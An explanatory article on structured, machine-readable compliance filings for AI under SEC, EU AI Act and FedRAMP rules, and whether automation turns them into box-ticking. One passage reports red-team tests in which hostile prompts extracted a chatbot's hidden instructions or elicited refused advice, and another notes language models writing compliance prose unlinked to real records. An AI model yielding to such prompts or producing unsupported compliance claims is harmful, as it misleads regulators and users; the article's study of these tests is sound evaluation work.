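# Structured machine-readable compliance filings for AI and the risk of automated box-ticking

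## What machine-readable compliance filings are and where AI rules call for them

A compliance filing is a document in which an organisation explains to a regulator how it has met a legal requirement. The filing is structured when its contents are in defined fields or carry defined labels, so that software can extract one item and compare it with the same item in thousands of other filings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises capital markets, has required companies to file their accounts this way since 2009. Lawmakers now want similar documents from AI developers, covering how they trained a model, how well it performs and what could go wrong with it. Software, including language models, can now fill in or write such documents at almost no cost. Critics fear this will lead to box-ticking, in which a company meets the form of a requirement without fulfilling its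 purpose.

United States law defines data as "machine-readable" if a computer can easily process it without human help and without losing any meaning, a definition repeated in the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026). Preserving the meaning is the hard part. Software can copy every word from an ordinary PDF and still have no reliable way to tell that a number on page 40 is last year's revenue in millions of dollars.

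### One figure, taken apart

If a company reports revenue of 4,215 in a table headed "in millions of US dollars", a human reader can tell what the number means from the row label, the column heading and the note at the top of the table. Software needs that information attached to the number itself. Companies attach it in their financial reports using a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). The same structure would work for a test result from an AI system, such as one from a hypothetical model that screens loan applications.

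| Part of the record | Revenue figure | AI accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Revenue, as an official dictionary defines it | Accuracy, the share of cases the model classified correctly |
| Value as printed | 4,215 | 91.2 |
| Unit | US dollars | None (a pure ratio) |
| Scale | Millions, so the full value is 4,215,000,000 | Hundredths, so the full value is 0.912 |
| Period or date | 1 January to 31 December 2025 | Test run of 14 September 2026 |
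| Subject | The company, by its registration number | The model, by name and version (3.2) |
| Qualifiers | Whole company, or one division | Test set (12,000 past applications, release 4); all applicants, or one group |

The last two rows matter much more in the right-hand column. Accounting rules fix how a company measures revenue, so the concept and the period nearly settle what the number means. An accuracy score means little unless the reader knows which cases it was measured on, because the same model can do well on one test set and badly on another. A regulator may also learn little about version 3.3 of a model from a score for version 3.2, whereas a revenue figure for 2025 normally stays valid.

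The label that identifies the concept is a tag, and the official dictionary of tags is a taxonomy. The main taxonomy for US company accounts comes from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards. A company that finds no suitable tag in it may create one, known as a custom tag or extension. Custom tags let a filer report something unusual accurately, but software cannot match the figures under them with other companies' figures.

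Filing systems also run validation rules, which are automatic checks on a filing's form or internal consistency. A rule might reject a period that ends before it begins, or flag a balance sheet that does not balance. A similar rule for the AI record could catch an accuracy above 100 per cent, or a test date earlier than the release of the test set. These rules do not check whether the contents are true. If the loan model scored 71.2 but an employee typed 91.2, the record would still pass.

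EU law has nothing for AI that resembles the accounting taxonomy. Under the EU's AI Act, providers (the companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name) choose their own performance metrics and explain why they suit the system, so nearly every figure would need a custom tag if it were filed in XBRL.

### How the SEC arrived at one document for two readers

The SEC moved to XBRL in stages. In 2005 it adopted rules requiring certain standard forms in XML, a general-purpose markup language. Filers could submit the XML directly or type their entries into a web form that converted them. The 2009 rule introduced XBRL for the financial statements of operating companies. At first, each company produced an ordinary document for human readers, then tagged a copy of the data and filed it as a separate exhibit. In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, which puts the tags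 inside the readable document so that people and software use the same file. The largest companies moved to it in 2019, a middle tier in 2020 and the rest in 2021. By June 2026, according to the SEC, 43 of the 55 forms, schedules and statements it had reviewed required at least some machine-readable data.

Since 2018 the SEC has extended Inline XBRL beyond financial statements to subjects such as cybersecurity risk management, where much of what companies report is prose. These additions are the most relevant to AI because most of what AI rules require is also prose. Software can use a tag to find a paragraph and identify its topic, but it cannot add up or rank paragraphs as it can revenue figures. Evidence from tagging financial figures therefore applies only partly to AI filings.

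### Who or what fills in the fields

A machine-readable filing need not be machine-generated, since a clerk can type structured data into a web form. A language model can also write a filing that isn't machine-readable, such as forty pages of free text that software can't reliably compare with other filings.

In the least automated filings, a person fills in the fields. On the SEC's web form, for example, the filer types the entries and the software only converts them to a machine-readable format. People mistype and misread instructions, but a person has at least looked at each entry.

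Software can also fill the fields from logs and test results. The program that runs the loan model against its test set could write the score, test set, model version and date directly into the record. OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language), a format the US government developed for security compliance documents, suits this kind of automation. But a mistake in the mapping from log to field will repeat in every filing until somebody notices, and the company still chooses which tests to run.

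At the highest degree of automation, a language model writes the text, which may have no link to an underlying record. A sentence such as "the provider reviews the training data regularly for bias" may summarise the minutes of actual reviews, or the model may have written it only because such documents usually contain sentences like it. Prose fields leave much more room for unsupported statements than fields for numbers and dates, so the mix of the two in AI rules affects how far a company can automate its paperwork without doing the work it describes.

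### The file on a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest documentation duties for high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, for example in schools, law enforcement or worker management. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to draw up technical documentation showing that the system complies. "Filing" is a loose word for this documentation, because the provider keeps it and produces it when an authority asks. Where the law requires a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale, the provider submits the documentation to that body.

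*Annex IV*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents under nine points. Six of them begin by requiring a "description": of the system, of its elements and development, of why the metrics are appropriate, of risk management, of changes over the system's life, and of the arrangements for monitoring it after sale. The points also require more concrete details: the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, the metrics used, the computing resources used, and test logs and reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. The invented loan-model record would fit here easily. But the annex doesn't prescribe fields, tags or a file format, so a provider can comply with a long prose document.

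Technical standards could change that balance. Providers that have applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance with the Act, list them, which makes it easy for software to compare their filings. Providers that have applied none must describe their own solutions in detail, and software can't easily compare those descriptions. But the standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

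*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Small and medium-sized firms, and now also "small mid-caps" that have outgrown that category, may supply the Annex IV elements in a simplified manner. Firms that do so must use a form that the Commission is to establish and that notified bodies must accept. The amended article sets no deadline for the form and doesn't specify its format, which could be structured data or a shorter essay.

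In other amendments, the European Parliament and Council dropped the plan for a compulsory template for post-market monitoring plans, reasoning that providers need room to fit monitoring to their own organisation. They told the Commission to publish a voluntary template by September 2027 instead. But for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some users of high-risk systems must carry out, the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises AI, is to develop a template questionnaire "including through an automated tool". The amendments also give public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation in a "machine-readable format", through the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act. An authority may find it hard to provide that format if it has received a long PDF from a provider.

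### The public register

The EU database of high-risk systems comes closest to structured data in the ordinary sense. Under Article 49, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration*, providers of most Annex III systems must register themselves and the system before putting it on the market. Providers who have concluded that their system is not high-risk, though it is listed in Annex III, must do the same. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for the public part of the database to be searchable, free of charge and machine-readable.

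The 2026 amendments removed two fields from the public entry for those exempted systems. One listed the countries where the system is on sale, and the other briefly summarised why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on and write down its assessment, which a national authority can request. The change is simpler and more proportionate, as the European Parliament and Council argue, but outsiders can now see only which condition a provider relies on and can't check its reasoning.

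### Forms for general-purpose models

Different documents apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that other companies build products on. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and supply information to the companies that build on the model. A voluntary Code of Practice offers a standard way to do this. The *Model Documentation Form*, available in a copy from IBF Solutions, is an example of a filing that combines data and prose.

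Some entries are structured fields. The provider ticks boxes for the kinds of input the model accepts and the sources of its training data, enters release dates, and gives the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to at least two significant figures. Other entries are prose, with recommended lengths of 20 words on the model's architecture, 200 on why the developers made their key design choices, and 400 on the design of the training process. The form is a word-processor document with spaces to type in and no underlying taxonomy, though a regulator could quickly build a spreadsheet from the ticked boxes and numbers.

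The precision of the figures depends on who receives them. The AI Office can obtain the parameter count itself, while national authorities and downstream companies learn only which of eight ranges it falls in. For the computation used in training, the AI Office gets two significant figures and national authorities get an order of magnitude. Providers give downstream companies their share of the information without being asked, but the authorities see an item only after the AI Office requests it and states a legal basis and purpose. A regulator that must request each item cannot scan all providers at once, and such scanning is much of the reason for using structured data in finance.

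The form also has no field for a test score. Its numbers cover the data, computation and energy that went into the model and the resources needed to run it, but not its performance. Performance figures appear more often in a model card, a short standard document that many developers publish with a new model to describe its purpose, performance and limits. Cards are mostly prose and follow a common outline, but each developer chooses which tests to report, so the tables of results may not match from one developer to the next.

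Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the AI Office. The template also combines fixed categories of data source with narrative description. Unlike the documentation form, the summary is public.

### What applies in December 2026

| Document | Form of the contents | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Annex III systems | Mostly prose, with metrics and test logs | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
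| Technical documentation, AI in regulated products | The same | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Simplified form for smaller firms | For the Commission to decide | Tied to the two dates above |
| Entry in the EU database | Defined fields | Duty not expressly postponed; database expected in the second half of 2027 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models | Tick boxes, ranges and figures beside prose | In force since 2 August 2025 |
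| Public summary of training data | Set categories beside prose | In force since 2 August 2025 |

The amending Regulation sets the high-risk dates, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* repeats them. The Annex III duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. On that day the Commission instead began enforcing the rules that already applied, including those for general-purpose models. According to the Commission, models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

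It is unclear when providers must register high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but not Section 5, which contains the duty to register. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission would not have the database ready until the second half of 2027, but that Section 5 could still imply a duty to register by 2 August 2026. A provider can fairly object that the rules defining a high-risk system are in Section 1, which does not yet apply, and that nobody can enter a system in a database that does not exist.

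Even under the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that launches a system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes may never have to compile an Annex IV file. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

Nobody can yet study how European regulators handle high-risk AI documentation, because no provider has had to produce any. The longest record of structured filing comes from financial reporting, where filers have had a shared dictionary and years of practice that AI providers lack. Whether structured filings for AI systems would improve oversight or become a paper exercise depends on four conditions. The contents have to be accurate, which no validation rule can guarantee. They have to remain specific to the system, even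 when a template or a language model makes last year's wording easy to reuse. Somebody at the regulator has to read or analyse the filings and act on what they find. And since nearly all of the evidence comes from the provider, its software or the AI system itself, the regulator needs some reason to trust a party that documents its own conduct.

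## The case that structured filings strengthen oversight

Supporters of structured filing expect it to help regulators in four ways. Software can read every filing, while staff have time for only a few. It can also compare firms' answers. A filing system can reject obvious mistakes before anyone relies on them. And a filing that draws its contents from the running system updates when the system changes, while a written description goes out of date. Supporters include SEC staff, the bodies that maintain XBRL, researchers who design documentation for AI systems, and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for US government agencies. Most of the evidence that structured filings are easier to read and compare comes from finance. The evidence on filings that update automatically comes from cloud security and a few trials on AI systems.

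### What investors gained from tagging

An investor who wants to compare the debts of 3,000 companies must either copy the figures from 3,000 reports or buy them from a data vendor. Tags remove most of that work. In their June 2026 summary of the research, SEC staff credit tagging with lower processing costs and several resulting effects. Share prices came to reflect more information about individual companies. Insiders lost some of their advantage over outsiders, as did local investors over distant ones. Companies also gained more easily traded shares, cheaper capital and, in some cases, lower audit fees.

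The staff also cite research finding that companies published more figures and reported their earnings more consistently once analysts, journalists and data firms could check accounts cheaply. This is probably the effect AI regulators would most like to repeat, because it is a change in how the filing firm itself behaves.

Some studies disagree. The SEC staff cite Blankespoor, Miller and White's early evidence on the mandate's market impact (2014) as contrary to the claim that tagging narrowed the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors. Tagging could widen that gap because a hedge fund with good software can do more with 3,000 tagged accounts than a private investor with a spreadsheet. The staff also list Dhole and colleagues (2015) as a dissent on whether accounts became more comparable, and Lambert and colleagues (2019) as a dissent on analysts' forecasts. The staff give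 no effect sizes for either side, so their summary supports the view that most studies found benefits but doesn't show how large those benefits were.

These gains also came through a public market, where anyone can download tagged accounts for free and many people have money at stake. Few outsiders will ever see an AI provider's technical documentation. The EU's public database and the summaries of training data may attract some readers, but a regulator that wants the benefits of comparing other filings will have to compare them itself.

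### When the reader is a language model

Language models can now read ordinary documents, but a 2025 paper by Farr, Johnson, Markelevich and Montecinos found that AI extracts figures more accurately from tagged data. Lugo (2026) describes the study in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*. The researchers had AI extract figures from 5,000 annual reports filed for 2014 to 2023. Its error rate was 18.24 per cent with plain text, 15.75 per cent with HTML (the format of web pages) and 9.19 per cent with XBRL data.

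In most of its mistakes, the model misread a real number, either by taking a figure from the wrong line or by missing a note that a table was in thousands or millions. Invented figures stayed below 2 per cent when the model had the filing to work from. XBRL almost eliminated the errors of scale, because companies must enter tagged amounts in full dollars. A model that overlooks the heading "in millions" will read revenue of 4,215 as about four thousand dollars, but it can hardly make that mistake when the amount is entered as 4,215,000,000.

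Tags helped less with the other errors, and roughly one answer in eleven was still wrong. The AI did worse on large and complex companies, and worse on footnotes than on the main statements. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, the model made more mistakes in some areas, particularly with HTML. Models have improved a good deal since the original paper, so these error rates are probably out of date, but the cause of the scale errors remains.

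The result should apply to the numerical parts of an AI filing. Figures for training computation can have more than twenty digits, and an error of scale would be serious. The result applies much less well to prose, such as a paragraph on risk management.

XBRL's promoters now make AI a large part of their case. The SEC staff cite one of them, the standards organisation behind xbrl.org, as a source on software that connects a language model to a database of tagged accounts. An analyst can type a question about two companies' cash flow over the past year, and the software fetches only the figures needed to answer it. A regulator could query a database of AI filings in the same way, provided the filings used the same tags for the same things.

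### The price of filing

Most of the cost falls on the companies. In 2018 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants surveyed 1,032 smaller companies and found a median cost of $2,500 a year for fully outsourced tagging and filing. Another survey that year, of 139 Nasdaq-listed and other companies, found a median of $7,500 for each quarterly report. SEC staff suggest the second group included more large companies with longer accounts. Prices fall as companies gain experience. Small companies paid 45 per cent less in 2017 than in 2014.

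Estimates of staff time differ more. The SEC estimates 53 hours per filing. XBRL US, which promotes the format, surveyed 26 companies in 2025 and got about 22 hours, but the SEC kept its own figure because the respondents might not have been typical.

Companies can catch some errors in structured filings before submitting them. XBRL US publishes free validation rules for this purpose, including one that flags a negative number under any tag that allows only zero or more. Without that rule, SEC staff might have to find the error, write to the company and wait for a corrected file.

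An AI provider's costs would differ from those of a company tagging its accounts, because the provider may first have to run tests, while the company already has figures produced under settled accounting rules. The SEC also pays to build and update its taxonomies and the systems that receive the filings, and someone would have to fund the equivalent for AI before providers could file anything comparable.

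### FedRAMP and the end of the security plan

Tagging leaves a company's prose where it was. FedRAMP wants to get rid of much of it.

Under FedRAMP's older route, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of security controls, a cloud provider writes a system security plan explaining in prose how its service meets each control. Neither the person who writes the explanation nor the person who reads it has to look at the service itself. In RFC-0024, a proposal from early 2026, FedRAMP traced these plans back to the 1980s, when the government first told agencies to write them and send them in for advice. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed the plans in 1990, it could not tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP considers the 2026 plans at best a minor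 improvement on a template NIST published in 1998.

A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, asks providers to show results through Key Security Indicators, which are measures of security outcomes. Under Rev5, for example, a provider might write that all its administrators log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Under 20x it might supply a daily query of its login system, with the result that 412 of 412 administrator accounts have a second factor switched on. If someone creates a 413th account without one, the next day's query will find it, whereas the sentence in the security plan will stay as it was. (The example and its figures are invented.)

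RFC-0024 would have carried part of this approach over to Rev5. It required machine-readable packages and recommended that providers replace narrative with "deterministic telemetry", meaning data that software collects directly from an authoritative source and that others could reproduce. FedRAMP expressly excluded the output of generative AI. Using a language model to describe a system's encryption would only automate the writing of the old security plan. The proposal also provided for a warning on hand-drawn diagrams, describing them as "artisanal artifacts" that might be unreliable.

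Most commenters were deeply concerned about the complexity of the change, and almost all asked for more time. FedRAMP narrowed the plan and postponed the dates in its notice of 25 March, *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026).

| Rev5 requirement | Original proposal | Outcome in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine-readable package | All services | Class D only (the old "high" level) |
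| Other services | The same | Some machine-readable data, the rest in semi-structured text |
| Deadline for new applicants | 30 September 2026 | 1 January 2027; 1 May 2027 for Class D |
| Start for certified services, at their annual assessment | 30 September 2026 | 1 November 2027 |
| Update after a significant change | By the end of the following month | Twice a year for Class D |

The last row weakens the argument that such packages stay current. A Class D provider that changes its service just after an update could leave the old description in place for about six months. FedRAMP continued to encourage telemetry for Classes C and D but did not require it.

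The March notice was provisional. The final version is part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP announced on 25 June in *Propelling Change* (2026). The rules took effect on 4 July and become mandatory on 1 January 2027, though some requirements have separate dates. FedRAMP opened 20x to applicants for the entry-level Class A on 3 August, and for Classes B and C, roughly the old "low" and "moderate" levels, on 31 August. It will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. According to FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*, the grace periods end on 1 February 2028, when services that don't follow the rules will lose their certification. The rules expire by the end of 2028.

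The final rules may go further than the March notice. For Rev5, they replace the base security plan with a short overview in both a human-readable version and JSON, a common data format. Schellman, an assessment firm, interprets the rules in *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together* as requiring JSON across the whole programme. FedRAMP also publishes its own rules as data, and only that version is authoritative, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

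The new route has attracted companies. Will (2026) reported on 3 November, in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn Class C under the full rules. Seven services held Class A, others including ChatGPT held pilot certifications, and nearly 100 more products had begun the process. This is good evidence that companies can produce such packages, but not yet that the packages reveal weaknesses a security plan would have hidden. 20x also leaves providers more freedom, which is in some tension with the goal of comparison. *Time for a Change*, a summary by another law firm, Crowell & Moring, notes that the rules largely expect providers to define and justify their own security methods. If two providers measure different things, their results will be hard to compare even when they are well formatted.

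### OSCAL and the agencies that must read the packages

FedRAMP already had a format for all this, OSCAL, which it had developed with NIST. FedRAMP says the work began in 2016, while *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), a presentation by the OSCAL Foundation, which promotes the format, gives 2018. NIST released version 1.0.0 in 2021, and FedRAMP received the first submissions in 2022. The foundation's timeline lists a "fresh start" at FedRAMP in 2024, a shutdown in 2025, and a decision in 2026 to leave OSCAL to industry.

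In 2025 FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations without receiving any OSCAL submissions. None of the formal participants in the first 20x pilot chose OSCAL either, although they had to submit material in some machine-readable format.

The OSCAL Foundation collected feedback on why. People found OSCAL technically sound but too complex and very difficult to adopt, with too few tools to help. They listed its flexibility as both a strength and a weakness, since a flexible format can be interpreted in different ways. If two providers encode the same safeguard differently, software can read both files and still fail to match them. FedRAMP responded to the format problem by allowing several formats, reasoning that software can convert one into another. Conversion works only where the fields in the two formats mean the same thing.

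FedRAMP described the underlying difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. Agencies had little reason to acquire tools for reading machine-readable packages when none existed, and providers had little reason to produce packages that agencies couldn't read. FedRAMP decided to require the packages from providers first, even if agencies initially used the data only to generate the old documents. But it declined to build software for providers, because that would have required three to five times its budget or more. AI regulators should expect the same difficulty, and they also have no format to start from.

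Whether agencies can read the new packages is uncertain. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the rules from May, says that agencies must make sure their compliance tools can take in and produce both OSCAL and JSON, but this doesn't show that they have such tools. In March FedRAMP wrote that agencies would "eventually" be able to draw the data directly from providers. In November it said that agencies were already using the pilot products widely, but Will reported that it lacked the data to demonstrate this. Even wide use wouldn't show that agencies can read the packages, because an agency can use a product without opening its security package.

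Machine-readable evidence had not yet removed FedRAMP's need for staff time either. The program received 26 complete submissions in the first 20x pilot but reviewed only 13 during that phase, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. It blamed unexpected demand and a government shutdown, both fair explanations. But for automation to cope with thousands of services, a reviewer will have to handle far more than 13 packages in a phase.

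### Two ways to structure the AI file

In *AI Cards*, Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) designed a similar document for the EU AI Act. It is a one-page summary of an AI system with nine sections, including its intended use, components, human involvement, risks and planned changes. Each card also has a machine-readable version that uses an ontology, a formal dictionary that also defines how terms relate to one another. One entry might record that a system carries a risk of discrimination, and a linked entry might record the provider's measure against it. An official could then search a collection of cards for every system that has the risk but no recorded measure against it.

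Their example is Proctify, an illustrative tool that watches students through a webcam during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. Its provider has found that it may be less accurate for students with darker skin, and that it raises more false alarms for students who wear glasses. The provider's measures against this include more diverse data and frequent accuracy tests. A search would confirm that Proctify has measures against discrimination, but not whether the data was diverse enough to make any difference, which a student with darker skin would want to know.

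The researchers surveyed 23 master's students, some of whom held senior jobs elsewhere. The students generally agreed that the machine-readable version would help with automated tools and with structuring the EU database, and their answers gave the cards a middling usability score of 66.3 out of 100. The researchers asked only for opinions and did not have the students use a card to find a fault in a system.

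AI Cards leave out much of the engineering detail. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) tried to supply it with three longer templates, for data, models and complete applications. Each team fills in its own template and refers to the others. The templates are text files that developers can keep in the same version-control system as their code, so an auditor can see who changed what and recover the description that applied on a given day. The researchers tried them on a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds a person's outline in a photograph, and a system that monitors safety on construction sites. The entry for the photograph model includes a warning to other developers that the model's accuracy varies with body shape.

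Lucaj and colleagues then interviewed 15 people, mostly developers and researchers in industry. Thirteen didn't know what the AI Act requires them to document. Several found the templates overwhelming. The interviews suggested that developers would mainly record information if software generated it as they wrote code and sent it straight to a report. The researchers acknowledge that documentation as thorough as theirs takes a lot of time and that companies may not keep it up. Their findings support automating documentation so that it gets done at all, but don't show whether developers still think about what the software records.

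### From a legal phrase to an automatic test

Both of these approaches describe a system, whereas *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes testing it. The paper points out that a model card listing a hallucination rate of 3 per cent stays the same when the rate in daily use rises to 9 per cent. Its framework translates parts of the AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail criteria, which software checks before a new version goes live, at release, and while the system is running.

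Article 15 of the Act, for example, requires "appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". It gives no number, and software can't test for "appropriate". Paul and Nandy therefore have the provider declare three figures. The baseline is the level of robustness that the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerated drop is how far performance may fall below it. The floor is a minimum for the field, from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The pass mark is then:

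pass mark = the larger of (floor) and (baseline − tolerated drop)

The table follows the criterion, which they call RT-3, through an invented case in which testers send a chatbot 200 hostile prompts.

| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Legal text | "Appropriate levels" of robustness, Article 15(1) |
| Declared figures | Baseline 95%, tolerated drop 3 points, floor 90% |
| Pass mark | The larger of 90% and 92%, so 92% |
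| Measurement | The chatbot resists 182 of 200 prompts, or 91% |
| Result | Fail |
| Stored evidence | A structured record linked to Article 15, with the result, the declared figures and their sources |

The stored record is the best part of the idea. An assessor who thinks three points is too generous can see the figure, ask for the reason and dispute it. In an ordinary audit, the auditor might make the same judgement without ever writing it down.

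The provider still has a great deal of control over the result. It states the baseline, so claiming less gives it an easier pass mark, down to the floor. It also chooses the tolerated drop and normally the prompts. RT-3 also checks that the pass mark is no lower than the floor, but the formula already takes the larger figure, so this check can fail only if the pass mark was set another way.

### What happened in two companies

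Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two working systems and compared the results with an audit by lawyers and engineers. One system was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day from a library of 84,000 documents. The framework found all eight problems the auditors had confirmed. It took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing the failures it had flagged. On the other system, which wrote marketing copy, the framework found all four problems the auditors had found.

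Some of the findings illustrate the argument for living documents well. The company rebuilt the chatbot's library every week without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The company hadn't updated its written fact sheet, but a criterion that compares the current library with the one on file detected the first rebuild. In another test, 23 per cent of hostile prompts got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, and 8 per cent got it to give advice it was supposed to refuse. Paul and Nandy report that the chatbot failed the criterion, but they don't give the pass mark in their account of the finding.

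Another finding depends heavily on a definition that was left unstated. Staff checked 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, which was far too few, according to the framework's calculation, to detect a 5 per cent drop in quality with 95 per cent confidence. If "detect" means having a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer when one in twenty is bad, 59 answers are enough, and the staff were close. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, they needed about 370. Both readings are statistically sound, and an assessor could not tell which one the provider had used from a record that contained only the two percentages.

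Paul and Nandy acknowledge that two systems are a small sample. They define a failure by their own reading of the Act and don't report how many of the framework's alarms were false. The saving in labour is still plausible, because the software took over collecting evidence and left people to interpret it.

### Duties that resist translation

The framework leaves out quality management, the formal conformity assessment and registration altogether. These duties are matters of organisation and procedure, and Paul and Nandy don't try to reduce them to tests. Contracts between a model's developer and the companies that build on it also need a human reader beyond a certain point. Paul and Nandy leave the remaining work on two other duties to future research: how finely to log a system that can answer the same question differently each time, and how to explain such answers.

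Even where a test exists, it may cover only part of the duty. One criterion checks only that the developer of the underlying model has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, so a poor summary would pass. For bias, the framework measures eight features of a chatbot's answers, such as how cautious they are and how many figures they contain, and looks for differences when only the user's apparent age, income, origin or gender changes. The company had done no bias testing before, and the framework found significant differences in three of the eight features on the advisory chatbot. But Paul and Nandy acknowledge that it will miss any unfairness that doesn't affect one of those features.

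They also assume that somebody has correctly decided whether the system is high-risk, which they regard as a legal judgement. A provider that wrongly decides its system isn't high-risk may never run the tests.

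## The case that automated filings hollow oversight out, and the view that checking decides

Supporters of structured filing assume that a company's documents reflect its work, so better documents give a regulator a better view of that work. Sceptics think a company may keep excellent records of a process that hardly affects what its engineers do. Scholars had worked out most of this argument by 2010 from studies of schools, employers and banks, long before a language model could write a compliance file. Others accept much of the sceptics' evidence but draw a narrower conclusion, that whether documents stay useful depends on whether anyone checks them.

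### Procedures kept apart from the work

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many departments, policies and procedures because funders, courts, professions and the public expect them, even when they have little effect on daily work. A firm with a personnel department looks responsible, whether or not the department hires better people. But the expected procedures are general and often fit a particular job badly, so enforcing them strictly would make an organisation inefficient, while dropping them would lose it support. Many organisations therefore keep the procedures on paper and let their staff work in other ways, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

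Decoupled organisations avoid measuring their results because the measurements would expose the gap between their formal structure and their actual work. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", as Meyer and Rowan put it, and schools play down measures of achievement. Inspection becomes ceremonial for the same reason. Accrediting bodies and government agencies cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because this is more stable than constant inspection. On this account, a regulator can unintentionally help to keep a filing empty.

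Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. A factory whose customers can test the product has to keep its formal procedures close to its actual work, while a school can let the two diverge. Some parts of an AI filing are also harder to judge than others. A lender can compare a loan model's predictions with later repayments, but an outsider will struggle to judge whether staff oversee the model properly. Prose about risk management and human oversight should therefore drift from practice sooner than test scores do. The EU's form for general-purpose models has no field for test scores, which fits the theory, although a lack of agreed tests would explain it equally well.

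The paper presents a theory and propositions for other researchers to test, but no measurements. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupling does harm overall. Staff who ignore the official procedure may coordinate well informally and do good work. Similarly, an AI provider with a formulaic risk file may still have careful engineers, but the regulator can't tell from the file whether it does.

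FedRAMP's proposal to replace prose with data from the running service is a direct attempt to reconnect filings with practice. Meyer and Rowan would expect companies to resist it, since close alignment "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Companies did object, but they complained about complexity and deadlines, and those complaints were reasonable whatever other motives the companies had.

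Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, took up the argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). British governments had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local services. Auditors could not easily judge surgery or teaching, so they examined the management systems meant to control quality. Organisations then had to make themselves auditable, which took effort and didn't necessarily make them better. Power saw decoupling as one likely outcome, in which a quality office deals with the auditors and leaves everyone else alone. He also described the opposite, colonisation, in which the audit changes the work itself and staff begin to pursue whatever the auditors measure.

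Automation could reduce decoupling but worsen colonisation. For example, if software sends the eight measurements in Paul and Nandy's bias test straight to an authority, the provider can't easily keep the filing separate from the chatbot. But its engineers will have good reason to work on those eight measurements and neglect everything else.

### Compliance as legal protection

A company has a stronger motive to appear compliant when the appearance protects it in court. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman traced how this happened in employment law, in work from a 1992 article to her book *Working Law* (2016). The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman argued that many of these were symbolic, but that judges came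 to treat their existence as evidence of compliance, so employers in effect helped shape the law that bound them.

The EU's AI Act leaves similar gaps, for example by requiring "appropriate" accuracy. If officials see files in the same vendor's format from hundreds of providers, they may come to regard its headings as what the law requires. Harmonised standards, once more of them exist, could prevent this by settling the question in a more open process.

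The legal scholar Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), examined the many areas of US law that reduce or remove a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. Courts and regulators can rarely tell whether a programme is effective, especially after an offence, and its outward signs are "easily mimicked". A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore protect itself with a programme that changes nothing. Honest companies also spend money on the structures that judges expect, even where they already prevent misconduct by other means, because they can't risk going to court without them.

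Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the compliance programmes recommended in US sentencing guidelines prevent offences, and none found that they do. In the most recent, McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers compared companies' programmes with their violations of workplace safety law. They found that the programmes did not deter violations, and that companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeat violations. They speculated that companies were using the programmes to hide managers' involvement or limit liability. The same correlation could also arise if companies already in trouble with inspectors set up more elaborate programmes in response.

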